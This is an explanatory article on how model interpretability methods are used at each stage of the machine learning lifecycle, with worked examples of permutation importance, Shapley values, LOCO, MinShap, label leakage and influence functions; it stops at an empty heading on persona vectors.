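# What model interpretability is used for at each stage of the machine learning lifecycle

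## The stages of a model's life and the main kinds of explanation

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine learning model works or why it gave a particular output. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in example data instead of rules that a programmer wrote, and often even the people who built it cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Interpretability is also called explainability, though some authors distinguish the two. For example, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) ties interpretability to how a model reached a decision and explainability to why. Usage is inconsistent, however, and the methods under either name are largely the same.

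People ask different questions about a model at different stages of its life. For example, a lender may want to score loan applicants by risk. Before any model exists, the developers need to know which facts about applicants are worth including, and the lawyers need to know whether using any of those facts would cause legal trouble. Once there is a candidate model, developers compare versions of it and reviewers look for cases where it behaves absurdly. After release, a loan officer wants to know why an applicant scored badly, the applicant wants to know what would change the result, and an engineer may want to know why the scores have become less accurate since last year.

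An explanation accounts for a model or for one of its outputs, and one that suits the engineer may be useless to the applicant. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that predicts whether a farmed abalone, a kind of shellfish, is old enough to harvest. Its developers ask which body measurements drive the predictions. Farm staff ask why one batch came out as not ready, auditors ask whether the model treats subpopulations consistently, and wholesalers want a justification for the price.

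### The lifecycle

The standard industry description of this sequence is CRISP-DM, a process model from 2000 that sets out the steps of a data-mining project, ending at deployment. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) describes it as still the most widely used method of its kind. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to machine learning and added a monitoring stage, because a model in service for years receives data unlike its training data. The table lists the six stages of CRISP-ML(Q), with questions that might arise at the lender.

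| Stage | What the team does | What someone may need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Business and data understanding | Sets goals and success criteria, checks feasibility, collects data and verifies its quality | Which facts plausibly bear on repayment? |
| Data preparation | Selects and cleans data, constructs features (the model's input variables) | Does a feature give away the answer, or stand in for something improper? |
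| Modelling | Chooses a type of model, trains and tunes it | Why does one version do better than another? |
| Evaluation | Tests on held-back data, checks robustness and explainability, decides whether to deploy | Does the model rely on a pattern that no lender would defend? |
| Deployment | Installs the model, tries it under real conditions and with real users | Why did this applicant get this score? |
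| Monitoring and maintenance | Watches inputs and performance, updates the model | What has changed, and where? |

Teams move back and forth between these stages. For example, they may return to the data after a poor evaluation result. Studer and colleagues list explainability among the requirements a team should set at the outset, alongside robustness, scalability and demand for computing resources. In modelling, it is one of six properties for comparing candidate models, and they note that in practice it may matter more than accuracy. In evaluation, it is a separate task in which domain experts examine the most influential features and judge whether they make sense.

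A large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, has a different lifecycle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers gather and filter text from across the internet, then pretrain the model to learn general patterns, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the resulting base model usable by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that they can verify as correct. They alternate between training and tests until the model meets their specification. They then combine it with other components, such as content filters and a chat interface, release it, and continue to update it while people use it.

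Such a model takes text as input, and nobody lists its features in advance. Its internal features, the patterns it uses to compute its output, form during training. The lender's choice of inputs corresponds most closely to the developer's choice of training text and of what to reward. The company that trains the model is often not the one that offers it to customers. Unless the developer has published the model's weights, the second company usually sees only inputs and outputs, so it can't use any explanation that needs the network's internals. Under European law, duties for general-purpose models begin with the pretraining run and extend to modifications made after the model is on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

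### Who does the work of interpretation

A process chart doesn't show who in a company tries to understand models, or for what purpose. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in banking, healthcare, social media, transport, manufacturing and other fields. The interviews lasted 52 minutes on average. They recruited participants through their own industry contacts, then asked those people to suggest others.

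They drew three roles from the transcripts. Model builders are the developers who design, train and test the model and connect it to the company's data. Model breakers are reviewers who know the domain, the product or the law well enough to find out what is wrong with a model, often without knowing much about machine learning. This group includes physicians, business analysts, product managers and auditors. Model consumers are the decision-makers who use the model's output. One person can have more than one role. The scheme has no role for the person the decision is about, who appears indirectly, for instance as the customer to whom a bank representative has to justify a refusal.

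Hong and colleagues also divide the work into three stages, each covering roughly two of the six stages in CRISP-ML(Q). During conceptualisation, most of the effort goes into selecting and constructing features. One data scientist called this the first step toward an interpretable model "even though we don't have any model yet". Developers ask business analysts which variables ought to matter. In heavily regulated industries, some developers also write a white paper with the auditors that explains what each feature means and argues that using it carries no legal risk.

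In the building stage, developers turn to tuning and comparing models. They study individual cases, rank features by importance and compare versions of a model. Interviewees described comparison as one of their most frequent tasks, but they had no established method for it. One interviewee had learned to skip the top features in the importance ranking, which tend to be unsurprising, and look at the fifth or sixth, where a client might find something new that it could influence.

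After deployment, people look for the root causes of problems and build the interfaces that show users explanations. The root cause may lie outside the model. One interviewee described a colleague who was asked to check the settings before a launch and said to reuse the previous ones. As a result, when something broke, nobody could tell at first whether the model or the surrounding software was at fault. Another interviewee reported that in lending, sales representatives were often more eager than customers to learn why the model had denied a loan.

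The study distinguishes three goals of interpretability. The most familiar is validating and improving models. A physician who worked on a model of patient mortality cared less about overall accuracy than about avoiding "catastrophic misclassification", such as a failure to treat a critical patient in intensive care. The second goal is to support decisions and discovery, and some models exist mainly for discovery. A team at a social media company modelled which users return in order to learn what is associated with returning, and treated predictive accuracy as secondary. The third goal is trust, which often meant trust between colleagues. Developers used explanations to persuade compliance staff and managers that their work was sound. This is a real use, but a wrong explanation can persuade colleagues as well as a right one, and one interviewee worried about teams that build "assumptions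 on top of assumptions" because everyone around them seems confident.

Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the authors acknowledge that they did not hear directly from every role they describe. They also left out settings in which no person reads the prediction. The study is good evidence of what developers say they do, but weaker evidence of what reviewers and decision-makers need. Because of how the interviewees were recruited, it also cannot show how often each use occurs.

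Another approach is to collect users' questions. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) expressed users' needs as questions they might ask an AI system, and used the list in interviews with 20 design practitioners. Paterakis and colleagues have since built a bank of 112 questions, sorted by part of the workflow and type of user. They matched the main questions to methods, none of which covers more than a few questions.

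### The main kinds of explanation

A very small model is enough to show how most of the methods work. Suppose the lender computes

risk score = 0.10 + 0.60 × debt ratio + 0.20 × payments missed in the last 12 months,

where the debt ratio is the share of income that goes on debt, and a higher score means a riskier applicant. The average debt ratio is 0.30 and the average number of missed payments is 0.5, so the average score is 0.38. One applicant has a debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments, and scores 0.80. Suppose too that the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.65.

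Anyone can read this model because its weights show how each input affects every applicant's score. The formula is therefore a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour as a whole. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as this applicant's 0.80. For language models, *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) gives an example of a local explanation: scores for the individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in one prompt.

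A model that people can read directly, like the lender's, is inherently interpretable. So are short rule lists and additive models in general, which sum a separate contribution from each input. Large neural networks and big collections of decision trees are not, so people rely on post hoc explanations, which they compute after the model is trained. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) argue in *Interpretable machine learning* that restricting a model's form makes it easy to describe correctly but can reduce predictive accuracy on complex data, whereas a post hoc method leaves accuracy unchanged but may describe the model wrongly. Studer and colleagues note, however, that readable models need not perform worse on structured data with meaningful features. For language models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a pretraining method that routes predictions through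 concepts developers define before training, so that they can directly compute each concept's contribution to the output.

**Permutation importance** is a global, post hoc measure of how much a model relies on a feature. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) gives a version for any prediction model. The lender would measure the model's error on applicants whose outcomes it knows, shuffle one column, say the debt ratios, so that each applicant receives somebody else's, and measure the error again. In symbols, with $L$ for the loss (the size of the error), $y_i$ for the true outcome of applicant $i$, and $x_i^{(j)}$ for that applicant's record after the shuffling of feature $j$:

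$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{(j)})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

If shuffling the debt ratio column causes a large rise in error, the model relied on that column. Deleting the column and training a new model would instead measure whether the training procedure can produce an accurate model without the debt ratio, since the new model might recover the same information from other columns. Shuffling can produce records that rarely occur, such as an applicant with no debt and six missed payments, and the resulting scores can mislead when features depend on one another, as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) and *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) both point out.

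**Shapley values** are attributions, or scores for how much each input contributed to an output. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Several researchers had already applied them to models when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now the common software for estimating them. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods share one form, in which contributions add up to approximate the output. These include LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around a single example. They also proved that only Shapley values, among explanations of this form, meet three conditions. The contributions plus a base value must equal the output exactly. An absent input must get a score of zero. If a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as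 before, whatever other inputs are present, its score must not fall.

Let $F$ be the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ the expected score when one knows only this applicant's values for the inputs in $S$. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what input $i$ adds when it joins the inputs already in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before $i$. The lender's model has two inputs, so there are two possible orders. With neither input known, the expected score is 0.38. Adding the debt ratio raises it by 0.12 to 0.50, and then adding the missed payments raises it by 0.30 to 0.80. In the reverse order, the missed payments raise the expected score from 0.38 to 0.68 and the debt ratio raises it to 0.80, so each input adds the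 same amount as before. The contributions are therefore 0.12 for debt and 0.30 for missed payments, and their sum, 0.42, is the difference between this applicant's score and the average. For a linear model, each contribution can be calculated more quickly as weight × (value − average), which gives 0.60 × (0.5 − 0.30) = 0.12 for debt and 0.20 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.30 for missed payments.

The calculation above assumes independent inputs, but among real borrowers, an applicant's debt ratio probably carries some information about missed payments. Suppose that applicants with a debt ratio of 0.5 miss 1.5 payments on average, and that those with two missed payments have an average debt ratio of 0.40. The debt ratio alone then raises the expected score to 0.70, and the missed payments alone raise it to 0.74. For the same model and applicant as before, averaging over the two orders now gives 0.19 for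 debt and 0.23 for payments. Lundberg and Lee treat independence as an optional simplification that makes the values easier to estimate, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) offers approximations that don't require it. Models with many inputs require estimation either way, because the number of sets $S$ doubles with each added input.

**Counterfactual explanations** describe what would have to be different for the output to change. With one missed payment instead of two, this applicant would have scored 0.60 and got the loan. With a debt ratio of 0.25, the score would have been 0.65, just inside the limit. Recourse is narrower and covers only changes that the person can make. The applicant could pay down debt but can't undo a missed payment, although this lender stops counting it after 12 months. So the input with the largest attribution may be one that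 the applicant can do little about.

**Training-data attribution** traces a model's behaviour to the training examples that caused it. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but repeating this for every example in a large dataset would take far too much computation. Decker and colleagues describe methods that instead estimate the effect from the finished model or from checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Some of these methods compute Shapley values for training examples rather than inputs. If the lender's records had marked a batch of repaid loans as defaults, such a method might point to them.

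Explaining language models requires some further tools. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides the methods into those that attribute a model's output to parts of the text, those that study the knowledge inside the model, and those that study the role of training samples. Work on a model's internals starts from its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input.

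A **probe** is a small classifier that reads a property from those activations. To find out whether a model's activations distinguish French from other languages, a researcher records the activations at one layer for French and other texts, trains the probe to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on new texts. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. Researchers can also run the same probe on successive checkpoints to see when an ability forms. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this approach with analyzing only the finished model.

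A probe finds only the property that someone thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** needs no such list. It is a second network, trained to turn each vector of activations $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild $h$ from that list. A common training objective is to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises having many active entries. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate internal feature. People label it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and many entries turn out to have a recognisable theme.

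Any of these explanations can be wrong about the model. **Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Murdoch and colleagues call nearly the same thing descriptive accuracy and distinguish it from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the world. For example, a faithful explanation of a bad credit model describes bad reasoning correctly. Anyone can check the lender's attributions against the formula, but a neural network has no readable formula. Checking that the attributions add up to the right total proves little, because wrong attributions of 0.21 and 0.21 would also sum to 0.42. Researchers instead change whatever the explanation identifies as important and see whether the output changes as it would if the explanation were right, and attribution methods sometimes fail this test.

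## Choosing and designing features

A list of attributions is only as clear as the feature names in it. If the lender's model has an input called x12, a loan officer may learn only that x12 raised the score, even from a perfectly faithful explanation. Developers therefore do part of the work of interpretation before there is a model, when they decide which facts to collect and how to represent them as inputs.

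A data scientist in banking described this stage to Hong and colleagues. The data scientist first asks the client to say in ordinary words what drives the outcome, then goes through the data dictionary, the list of available variables and their definitions, with the client's teams to learn which variables they think apply. A data engineer at a major bank said that developers must also convince a model risk officer, explaining why they need the model, whom it will affect and why they believe it will not introduce bias. Developers who design the features with compliance staff find it easier to gain their trust when the finished model comes up for validation. But if developers write a white paper defending each feature at this point, they can only base the defense on what the features mean. Nobody yet knows how the model will combine them, and several harmless-looking features may together stand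 in for one that the law forbids.

### Features people can reason about

Giving features plain names does not solve the problem. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with social workers who screen reports of possible child abuse and decide which to investigate. The screeners had a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by a lasso regression, which is a linear model trained in a way that sets many weights to zero. The model used over 400 hand-made features on demographics, criminal history and earlier referrals. In user studies, the screeners also saw how much each feature contributed to the score.

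The model was inherently interpretable and its features were in readable English, yet most of the confusion and distrust came from the features. One was "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed to the screeners to have nothing to do with abuse. One expert noticed that two missing parental birth dates lowered the predicted risk considerably, and could not see why that would protect a child. Missing dates may mean that the agency knows little about a family, but the explanation didn't indicate this.

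From this and four other projects, Zytek and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of properties that a feature can have.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Model-compatible | Has a format that the model accepts | A colour converted to numbers |
| Model-ready | Has the exact form that the developers intend for the model | Horsepower on a standardised scale |
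| Readable | Contains only words and codes that the user knows | "Mother is missing date of birth", not "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | Has the wording that the user would choose | "The child has no siblings", not "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | Refers to a quantity that the user can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Gives the user reason to expect a link with the outcome | Missing birth dates fail here |
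| Abstract concept | Combines raw data into an idea that the user already has | Participation in an online course |
| Trackable | Comes with a link to the raw data | Mean heart rate, shown with the recording |
| Simulatable | Lets the user recompute it | "Test grade over time" fails, since the formula is unclear |

Developers mostly need the first three properties, decision-makers mostly need the next three, and anyone may want the last four. The properties can conflict. For example, a participation score is easier to understand than a dozen counts of videos and homework attempts, but it doesn't show how its designers weighted those counts.

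Preparing data for a model often removes information people need to understand its explanations. Many models can't accept categories, so developers replace a column such as gender with one yes/no column per value, and the explanation then reads "gender is male: TRUE". Zytek and colleagues recommend converting features back to a readable form before showing them to anyone, by merging the yes/no columns, undoing any rescaling and marking the values that software filled in for missing data. Developers can also group ages into infants, toddlers and teenagers instead of equal intervals, or add three kinds of abuse referral into one total. Clinicians who used a model of complications after heart surgery often found the pulse recording more useful than its average.

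The taxonomy is based on its authors' own experience, and they call it partial. They also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features, and only one had measured interpretability in a user study. The taxonomy is a sensible checklist, but there is little evidence about which feature properties matter most.

### Selecting features with a trial model

Experts may propose hundreds of candidates, and every feature costs something to collect, maintain and defend to reviewers. A common way to shorten the list is to use a trial model:

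1. Set aside test data.
2. Train a model on all the candidates.
3. Score each feature's importance and rank the features.
4. Drop the weakest.
5. Retrain on the rest and compare the two models on the test data.
6. Repeat until accuracy falls by more than the team will accept.

A ranking used to choose features must not use outcomes in the test data. Otherwise the test data influences which features are chosen, which *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) counts as a form of data leakage.

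Zhao, Liu and Parilina (2025), in *Strategic Inputs*, tried one round of this procedure with four types of neural network on ten public datasets. They ranked features by either permutation importance or ShapG, their own approximation to Shapley values, then dropped the lowest 20% and retrained. Accuracy on classification tasks fell by an average of 3.7% with permutation importance and 3.5% with ShapG. On regression tasks, where the model predicts a quantity, the share of variance explained fell by 1.4% with permutation importance and 9.0% with ShapG. Training time fell by between 4% and 19% on average. Three of the datasets have fewer than ten features, though, so the lowest-ranked fifth may well include something useful.

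### Three questions about importance

Whether a feature counts as weak depends on the question. **Permutation importance** measures how much the trial model, as it stands, relies on the feature. A **Shapley value** measures the feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can join. For selection, the value of a set of features is usually how far it reduces prediction error over all cases, instead of its effect on one applicant's score. **Leave one covariate out**, or LOCO, measures what the developers would lose by removing the feature and refitting the model:

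$$\text{LOCO}_j = E\big[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\big] - E\big[(Y-\mu(X))^2\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the best prediction of the outcome $Y$ from all the features, and $\mu_{-j}$ is the best prediction without feature $j$. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) show in *Feature Importance* that the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores over smaller models when value is measured by prediction error. They doubt this averaging helps, because most of the smaller models predict badly and nobody would use them.

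The three measures give different results when features overlap. Suppose the lender records the debt ratio twice, once from the application form and once from a credit bureau, and the two values are always the same. Leaving out either copy does not make predictions worse, because the refitted model uses the other. LOCO is therefore zero for both, and a developer who dropped every feature with a zero would lose the debt ratio. Shapley values split the credit between the copies. Permutation importance depends on how the trial model divided its weight between them, and may give one copy all the credit. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that a feature can get a large Shapley value even when the outcome does not depend on it, merely because it duplicates features that do matter. Removing one feature at a time and recomputing the scores protects against losing both copies, but requires many more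 rounds of training.

### The chain example

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example in which Shapley values mislead a developer who wants a short list of features. Three features form a chain that leads to the outcome: $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$. These could be four monthly readings of an account balance, each equal to the last plus a random change. The first reading and the changes are all independent, each with variance 1. A model needs only the third reading to predict the fourth.

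The variance of $Y$ is 4, which is the expected squared error of a prediction that uses no features. Knowing $X_1$ leaves three unknown changes and an error of 3, so $X_1$ alone reduces the error by 1. By the same reasoning, $X_2$ alone reduces it by 2 and $X_3$ alone by 3. A set of features reduces the error by as much as its latest member does alone, because earlier readings add nothing once a later one is known. From these values we can calculate how much each feature reduces the error for every order in which the features are added.

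| Order of joining | $X_1$ adds | $X_2$ adds | $X_3$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_3$ first, the others in either order (two orders) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| $X_2$ first, the others in either order (two orders) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $X_1$ first, then $X_2$, then $X_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_1$ first, then $X_3$, then $X_2$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average over all six orders (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

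All three Shapley values are positive, so a rule that keeps every feature with a positive value keeps two that are useless once $X_3$ is included. LOCO gives 0, 0 and 1. Permutation importance gives 0, 0 and 6 for a model that has learned the best predictor exactly, since shuffling $X_3$ raises the squared error from 1 to 7. The Shapley values correctly describe how informative each reading is on average, but the developer needed to know which readings are redundant.

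Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, had made the same point with a taxi that passes two passengers' homes on the way to a third. The fare depends only on the farthest home, yet the passengers' Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. In another of their examples, ranking features by Shapley value leads to a bad choice. Features 2 and 3 are worth 7 each, and also 7 together. Feature 1 is worth nothing alone, but adding it to either or both of the others raises the total to 10. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, so a developer who keeps the top two features gets 7, when feature 1 with either of them would have given 10.

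Fryer and colleagues also simulated a case closer to ordinary data. The outcome is the sum of three independent features plus noise, and a fourth feature, $Z$, is the same sum with separate noise. $Z$ is redundant given the other three, but its Shapley value is 0.26, compared with 0.16 for each of them. Keeping the three features with the highest values therefore retains $Z$ and drops a real cause, which lowers the share of variance that the best model can explain from 75% to 62.5%. Ranking by average absolute SHAP value led to the same mistake. SAGE, a variant that attributes the model's error instead of its output, correctly ranked $Z$ last. SHAP did poorly in all three experiments where they tried both methods, and SAGE did well in two.

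### Taking the minimum

Zheng and Raskutti propose taking the minimum of each column in the same table of orderings, instead of the average. This keeps a feature only if it adds something in every order. In the chain, it keeps only $X_3$.

The rule works under a condition called null monotonicity, which means that a feature that adds nothing to one set of features also adds nothing to any larger set containing that set. Under this condition, a feature's minimum is zero exactly when its LOCO score is zero. In theory, the two methods therefore select the same features, and any advantage of MinShap must come from steadier estimates on limited data.

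Features that help only in combination violate the condition. In the example with values of 7 and 10, feature 1 adds nothing on its own, so its minimum is zero and the rule discards it. The rule also discards each of the other two features, because each adds nothing when the other two features are already present. To exclude such cases, Zheng and Raskutti assume faithfulness, which here does not have the meaning it has for explanations. It means that variables are independent only where the causal structure makes them so, never because effects happen to cancel. They concede that near-cancellations are common in small samples, and offer variants that let a feature fail in some orderings.

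They also assume that the outcome does not cause any of the features. Suppose the lender's collections department keeps a list of people who have defaulted or moved house without notice. Moving is unrelated to default in general, but anyone on the list who has not moved must have defaulted. Moving therefore becomes informative once the list is among the features, and the condition fails.

Contributions estimated from real data are noisy, so MinShap samples some orderings and keeps a feature if its smallest contribution exceeds a threshold that depends on the noise. On four simulated problems, each with 20 features and 3,000 records, MinShap selected relevant features more accurately than LOCO and chose more similar sets from one simulation to the next. The average overlap between sets was 0.98 for MinShap and 0.71 for LOCO on one problem, but only 0.78 and 0.74 on another. Repeating LOCO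 on many subsamples and keeping the features it chose most often worked about as well as MinShap on three of the four problems, but took much longer. The paper's own simulations therefore provide modest support for MinShap, and its main benefit so far is speed.

### Importance measures on benchmark data

Most of these counterexamples are small and artificial, and the choice of measure often matters less on larger collections of data. In *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an algorithm that creates features by randomly recombining formulas and uses importance scores to decide which formulas to leave intact. They compared SHAP, refitting without the feature, and built-in importance, a score that comes with the trained model, such as the size of a weight. Across 98 regression datasets, test results with built-in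 importance were statistically indistinguishable from those with SHAP on 93 datasets and from those with refitting on 88. This test is indirect because the scores only guide a search, but it suggests first trying the measure that takes the least computation.

For decision trees, built-in importance adds up how much the splits on a feature improve the fit. *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) advises against it because it tends to overrate continuous features, and recommends permutation importance or SHAP instead. But built-in importance did well in the largest of these comparisons, *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), which ran 15 selection methods, including random choice as a baseline, on 71 real datasets and trained five types of model on the selected features. Selecting features by the built-in importance of random forests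 or single decision trees gave some of the highest accuracy. The benchmark includes LOCO but neither SHAP nor permutation importance, so it can't show whether built-in importance is better than those two. Despite its bias, built-in importance may be good enough for discarding weak features, but it is a poor basis for telling a reviewer which features matter most.

Schäfer and colleagues found the F-test, which examines each feature's relation to the outcome separately, to be the most balanced choice. It was fast, chose similar features when they resampled the data, and rejected the columns of random noise they had added. Redundant features are harder to reject than noise, and in the chain, an F-test with enough data would rate all three readings as relevant. Methods that add or remove features step by step were slow and unstable and gave low accuracy, though the one-hour limit on each run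 put slow methods at a disadvantage.

Feature importance rankings change with the sample. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) reports that combining several models and explaining their combined prediction gives steadier rankings than explaining each model and averaging the scores. Using a more accurate model improves rankings less reliably. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared boosted trees with two networks pretrained for tabular data, using simulations in which the true importance of each feature was known. The networks were clearly better at finding features that are informative on their own, but many differences were close to zero for importance given the other features, which is the measure that reveals redundancy.

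### When a feature gives away the answer

Another, simpler problem with the collections list is that the lender has no such list for someone who is still applying. Label leakage occurs when an input contains the answer, or information that arises only after the outcome. Testing on held-back data doesn't reveal the leak, because that data has the same columns. Selecting features by importance makes the problem worse, because a leaking feature usually ranks high and so stays in after every round.

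Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, using records of 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. They trained three models to predict death in hospital from diagnostic billing codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory values or medications. On patients held out of training, the models reached an AUROC between 0.971 and 0.976. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Published models that had far more information about the same patients scored lower.

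The list of important features explains why. Brain death, cardiac arrest and an encounter for palliative care were among the strongest predictors. Staff finalise the codes only after discharge, so a doctor could not have used these predictions to help the patient. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 published prediction studies based on this database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs, even though both databases' documentation warns against it. The review can't show how common the error is with other hospitals' data.

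The usual warning sign of leakage is an implausibly good result from one or a few features. The developers of a student dropout model in *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) became suspicious when it scored perfectly in every test, and found current enrolment status and a graduation flag among its inputs. But leakage can also produce believable scores. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), ten models all had an AUROC of about 0.89, in line with earlier publications. Removing two features that record what happened after a diagnosis lowered each model's AUROC by about 0.05. A leaking feature can also seem unrelated to the outcome. One of the hospital models relied on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, possibly because doctors take the time to record minor conditions only when a patient is stable.

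Developers could miss such a feature if they study only the top of an importance ranking, or miss brain death if they skip the top as too obvious. It is safer to fix the moment of prediction and check whether each candidate feature's value would be known by then. Timestamps can mislead. American hospitals, for example, flag diagnoses as "present on admission", but staff assign the flag only after they have coded the diagnosis. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to go by the time at which the record system stored a value, and to publish the source and timing of each type of variable. The lender's white paper would then also list the date on which the lender first knows each feature's value.

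## Choosing training data and training signals

Developers of a language model choose training examples and rewards because, unlike the lender, they have no table of features to prune. Nobody can read all the candidate examples. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb, one public collection of web text, holds up to 15 trillion tokens. Post-training datasets are smaller but can still contain hundreds of thousands of examples. Developers can have another language model read and grade the examples, so a method that uses a model's internals has to work better than that or cost less.

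### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics and are a form of training-data attribution. They estimate how a prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training data, without retraining the model. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Give the example $z$ slightly more weight in training. The parameters then move in a direction that lowers the loss on $z$, until the rising loss on the other data stops them. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how steeply that loss rises.
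2. Multiply this shift by the gradient of the prediction $f$, which converts a change in parameters into a change in the prediction.
3. Reverse the sign and scale the result, since removing one of $n$ examples takes away a weight of $1/n$.

With $\ell(z)$ for the loss on the example and $\nabla$ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, the result is

$$f_{\text{without } z} - f_{\text{with } z} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

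Suppose the lender uses a model that predicts the same number of missed payments for everyone, and trains it on four borrowers who missed 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss is half the squared error, the trained model predicts the average, 4. The gradient of the loss on the last borrower is 4 − 10 = −6, and $H$ and $\nabla f$ both equal 1. The formula estimates that removing this borrower would change the prediction by −6/4 = −1.5. Retraining on the other three gives a prediction of 2, so the true change is −2. The estimate is a quarter too small because one borrower in four is a large share of the data. With 1,000 borrowers, the error would be 0.1%.

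For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 49 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. EK-FAC approximates it with smaller matrices for each layer. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection. Some researchers replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature.

Even an exact Hessian would not make the estimates fully reliable. The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is often untrue of large networks. Developers also usually want to remove many examples at once, and adding up individual scores ignores how examples interact. Duplicate examples, for example, may each look unimportant, like the lender's two copies of the debt ratio. Each score also relates to only one output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the highest-scoring examples often share words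 with that output but little of its meaning, and that simple keyword matching can find the source of a fact just as well.

In 2017, Koh and Liang used influence functions to find mislabelled examples. People in industry told Decker and colleagues that they wanted help with wrong labels, but few of these people seemed to use such methods.

### Choosing demonstrations for a robot

Influence functions have had some of their clearest successes in robotics, where datasets are small enough for repeated retraining. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses them to choose training data for robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Some demonstrations make the robot worse, even though every one ends in success. To find them, the researchers let the trained robot attempt the task and mark each attempt +1 for success or −1 for failure. They estimate how much each demonstration influenced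 each action the robot took, multiply by the mark, and average over the attempts to get the demonstration's score. A demonstration that mostly encouraged actions in failed attempts scores low. The researchers remove the low-scoring demonstrations and retrain the robot.

A variant of the method outperformed a published model on Transport, a simulated task for two robot arms, while using fewer than 33% of the 300 demonstrations. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as an example of a practical gain from interpretability, but the share of data needed depends heavily on the task. About 15% was enough for Lift, while removing almost any demonstration reduced performance on Square.

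In a test with a physical robot, the demonstrations showed a bin being tucked under a shelf-like receptacle, by sliding in two thirds of them and by lifting in the rest. The researchers then changed how weight was distributed in the bin so that sliding no longer worked, and the original robot failed every time. When trained on data selected by influence, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of 25 attempts. The variant that did so well on Transport did not help here. It combines influence with a measure of demonstration quality, and that measure wrongly penalised the more varied demonstrations of lifting the bin. Another quality-based method chose demonstrations that people rated more highly, but robots trained on them did no better than those trained on CUPID's selection. Estimating influence over the whole dataset takes about as much computation as training the robot's model, which would be a serious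 obstacle for a large language model.

### Persona vectors

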